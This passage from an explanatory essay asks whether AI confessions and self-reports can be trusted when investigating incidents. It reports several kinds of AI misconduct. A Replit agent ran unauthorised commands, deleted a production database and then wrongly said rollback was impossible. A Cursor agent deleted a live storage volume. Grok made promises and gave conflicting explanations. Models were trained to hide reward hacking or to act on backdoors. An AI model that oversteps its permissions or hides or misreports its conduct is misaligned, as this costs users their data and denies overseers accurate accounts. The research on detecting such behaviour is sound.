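Investigators also need to know whether a model can tell its own past actions from someone else's. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) started with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose independent or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's side of the conversation.

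When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers had inserted it. It never disowned a reply that was its own. With more helpful prompting, it identified 95 per cent of one kind of insertion. It often went back to its usual preference without reporting that anything was wrong, so a model may reject words without denying that it wrote them.

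In a more serious test, the inserted text showed an assistant taking harmful actions. Opus 4.5 correctly disowned 88 per cent of these records. But Wang and colleagues could not compare this with how it responds to harmful actions it has taken itself, because it is hard to get it to take any. Opus 4.5 may have recognised that someone else wrote the text, or it may disown any conduct that doesn't fit its character, including harmful actions of its own.

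Results from programming tasks make the second possibility more worrying. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successes. The test software had accidentally added hidden formatting tags that affected some judgements, and removing them changed the results substantially. Wang and colleagues also cite Khullar and colleagues, who found that models judge an action more favourably when the context implies that they performed it. A model that accepts responsibility for the deletion may therefore still excuse it.

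Models rarely point out, without being asked, that a reply attributed to them is not theirs. Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's replies in each conversation and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement. If Monday's session continues without objecting to the log, that is no evidence that the log is accurate.

### A second persona trained to review the first

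Telling a model to answer as an auditor may not be enough if training has taught it to hide what it does. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) created an "honest persona" by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could switch on and off. The main model writes its answer with the adapter off, so the adapter cannot influence the answer. The researchers then switch the adapter on and add a line such as a promise to review the answer honestly. The honest persona writes a review that ends with PASS or FAIL.

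Training the persona required examples of misconduct that was not obvious from the answer alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each task with two sets of instructions. In one example, a user submits an essay for feedback. The neutral instructions say only to be helpful, while the biased ones say to avoid upsetting the user. Claude then saw the answers from both sets and wrote the review the honest persona should learn to give. The dataset had 28,321 examples on 11 topics, from six models.

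The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Researchers had invented these flaws, so an outsider had no way to know about them. One flaw rewarded the model for giving the populations of countries in brackets, even where they were irrelevant. Further training had taught the model never to admit that it exploited the flaws.

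| Reviewer | Flawed answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the honest persona | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Best version of the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama is an outside reader, so its 46.1 per cent shows how much a reviewer can detect from the text alone. The honest persona did far better, with almost no false accusations. It also often described the invented flaw, which would be very hard to do by guessing.

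This is good evidence that a second persona can report something that the first conceals, but the report may not be a memory of a particular act. Dietz and colleagues also trained a version in which the adapter came on only after the answer, so that the persona used exactly the numbers the main model had stored. The more successful version processed the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which slightly changed those numbers. If the persona relied on a trace of the original decision, the version with the unaltered numbers might be expected to do better, but its overall accuracy was 85 to 87 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the other. Dietz and colleagues had anticipated that an adapter active throughout can learn to bring out signs of misconduct as it processes the answer, which may explain the difference.

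They also activated the honest persona in an empty conversation. It often admitted to the flaws and listed specific ones. Since there was no earlier answer to review, it must have drawn on tendencies stored in the weights. A similar persona might reveal on Tuesday that the company's model tends to delete accounts carelessly, but that would not show what the model did on Monday.

Dietz and colleagues warn that the persona may also use shortcuts, such as predicting what Claude would have written about an answer. They estimated this effect with a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, by pairing answers with the wrong instructions. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a persona trained on Gemma's own answers and by 4.5 points for one trained on answers from another model, Qwen. Gemma had not written Qwen's answers and could not have inside knowledge of them, so the researchers attributed roughly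 4.5 of the 9.2 points to shortcuts and the other 4.7 to knowledge of the model's own reasoning.

The persona was also very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, which would leave the persona nothing to detect. The same could be true of Monday's deletion. If the agent mistook the customer's account for a test account, its internal state might contain no sign of wrongdoing for even an honest persona to report. The method would be more useful if the agent had recognized the account as a customer's and deleted the records anyway.

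The honest persona can also be manipulated. An automated attacker got it to approve harmful answers after about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence to the review instructions protected the persona in one model through 50 attempts, but no wording the researchers tried protected it in another model.

### Reports about tendencies

A method that reveals tendencies could still help engineers decide what to repair. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train an adapter for each model they examine, using data from that model's most recent training. They find the pattern of internal numbers that distinguishes this data from ordinary prompts, then train the adapter to keep that pattern active while the model answers general questions, such as whether it responds in any unusual way.

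Researchers tested eight versions of the Qwen3-14B model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. One replied in French whenever a rare marker appeared in the prompt, and another slipped poisonous ingredients into fish recipes. Each version answered 100 questions five times, and a question counted as a success if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour. The average success rate was 66 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter to work on many models.

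The new method also produced fewer false confessions, but 29 per cent of its answers still described a distinctive behaviour that did not match the real one, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier method. Even when the model identified the behaviour correctly, it often invented the circumstances. The French-speaking model, for example, might say that it switched languages when a user greeted it in Spanish. The company could learn from such a report that its agent deletes accounts it should keep, but the stated reason might be false.

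The reports seem to depend on what a model has learned and not just on the data used to train the adapter. Kutsyk and Zieliński examined the French-speaking model at five stages of its training. At most 8 per cent of questions produced a correct report before the model reliably switched to French, and more than half did afterwards.

They also scored Split Personality Training on the French-speaking model. By their usual standard, it succeeded on 44 of 100 questions. But when they required an answer to mention "French" or "France", its score fell to zero, while their own method's score fell only from 90 to 85. The reviews that had counted as successes contained confessions to things like "hidden behavioral patterns", which could describe almost any model.

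Kutsyk and Zieliński call the comparison preliminary, and it favoured their method because their adapter had learned from the French model's own training data, while the honest persona had learned from general examples of misconduct. The persona was also reviewing the model's answers to questions about the model itself, whereas Dietz and colleagues had mainly tested it on answers that contained the misconduct. The result is more useful as a warning about scoring, because a judge who already knows the charge can mistake a vague confession for an accurate one. A manager who already believes the agent deleted the records can make the same mistake.

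### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

A confession can mix true, false and uncheckable claims, as one did after the July 2025 database deletion that Arbel and colleagues cite. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a Replit coding agent when the database was deleted. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorised commands and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part".

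Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the agent's central admission that it had deleted data from the production database, the one in live use. If the record of its commands was still in its context, the agent could have made this admission by reading that record, without any insight into its internal state.

The agent's account of the damage was wrong. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version because it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had accepted the agent's expert-sounding claim, he might have abandoned recoverable data. The agent had told the truth about the deletion, but that did not guarantee that its other reports were accurate.

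The agent also gave a motive. According to Tom's Hardware, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked to rate how badly it had behaved, gave itself 95 out of 100. A log can show that a deletion followed an empty query result, but not that the agent panicked. People often explain mistakes this way, so a model trained on human writing could give the same explanation whatever had caused the deletion. The apology is no better as evidence, because Lemkin had asked for one. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin pressed the agent hard and requested a grovelling letter to Replit's support staff.

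Masad's remedies would help whether the agent had panicked, misread an instruction or done something else. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

A deletion in April 2026 resembled the software company's even more closely. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the agent tried to fix a mismatch in login credentials by deleting a storage volume that held live data and recent backups. In his published account, Crane said the agent had "confessed in writing". The Verge advised caution because some details came from the chatbot itself.

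Facts that anyone could check without asking the agent explained much more. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decisions. The hosting company, Railway, let a single command erase a volume without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume. The agent had also found an access token with much broader permissions than PocketOS had realised. Someone could have discovered all this by inspecting the token and Railway's settings, even if the agent had denied everything.

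### Grok's explanations of other people's decisions

A chatbot has even less information about a decision when a company or another piece of software made it. In 2025 the social network X suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. Robertson's *Grok Chatbot's Suspension Reveals Unreliable Explanations from AI* describes how Grok then gave several conflicting reasons. It said users had reported its statements about Gaza as hate speech, but it also blamed a platform error and changes xAI had made to its content.

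One of these explanations may have been right, but the suspension was an action on an account, and unless someone had put the reason into Grok's context, the model could only guess from public posts and its general training. It was like a patient who wakes up in a police cell and has to work out from the charge sheet why she is there. Grok's conflicting answers at least revealed the problem. If it had repeated the same guess every time, readers might have assumed it knew the reason.

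In January 2026 news outlets reported that Grok had admitted to "lapses" that let users create sexualised images of women, and had said it was fixing them. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objects that there was no evidence that xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, accepted any failure or was changing anything. Five days later, reporters at Wired found that Grok was still producing pictures of women in bikinis or underwear every few seconds. Grok could not make the repairs it had promised, because only people at xAI could change the filters. The way to find out whether they had done so was to test the image generator.

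### What an apology, a denial and a statement of values prove

A persona's apology shows only that an apology was a likely reply in that conversation. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots produce the words of an apology because people say such things, and that they are probably not the kind of agent that can take responsibility. Even if that is wrong, an apology alone is poor evidence of what happened, since Shane received one for a conversation that never took place. An apology is useful to an investigator only if it contains a checkable detail that the question did not supply, such as the exact command that deleted the records.

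How much a denial proves depends on which session makes it. If Tuesday's assistant says it has no record of deleting anything, it is probably describing its context correctly, but that does not show that the model is innocent. Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that whether it says "I" did it may depend on how it has learned to use the word. A denial from Monday's session is better informed but still weak evidence, because some models disown work that failed and Opus 4.6 disowns nearly everything. The version of Llama that had learned to hide its conduct denied it every time.

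A statement of values is evidence of how a persona describes itself. If the chat assistant says that it would never delete a real customer's records, its statement resembles an alter's testimony that assault is wrong. Such testimony does not show what the alter knew during an assault. The coding agent might have said the same as the chat assistant on Monday morning and still deleted the records, either because it misidentified the account or because it did not act on the value it stated. Engineers can test the statement as a prediction by giving the model similar accounts in a system where no real records can be lost.

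The investigator should therefore collect records before questioning anyone. The most urgent is the complete log of Monday's session, including its instructions, the list of accounts, every command and every result, because attempts to repair the damage can destroy it. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback feature reverses both database changes and the "AI conversation context". A company that restored its data this way before copying the log could erase the agent's record of the deletion.

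The investigator should next check records that the model did not write. The database's own log shows which command ran, when, and under whose access token. The permissions on that token show what the agent could do. The investigator should also check the backups, since the Replit agent was wrong about whether the data had survived. If these records conflict with the agent's account, the investigator should believe the records unless there is reason to think someone altered them.

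The company should also save the exact version of the model, its settings and any notes carried over from earlier sessions, so that engineers can reload the session. Any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion deserves attention because nobody had yet accused the agent of anything. But that reasoning may leave out what mattered. Dietz and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25 per cent of the time.

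It is worth asking Monday's session for an explanation only after that. The investigator can reload several copies of the session and ask each a neutral question, such as what happened to the account, before anyone accuses it or asks it to apologise. She can also give the same log to an outside model and compare the answers to see what the session adds. If the session's explanation is that the account name contained the word "test", she can check this by reloading the session from just before the deletion, changing the name and seeing whether the agent still tries to delete the account.
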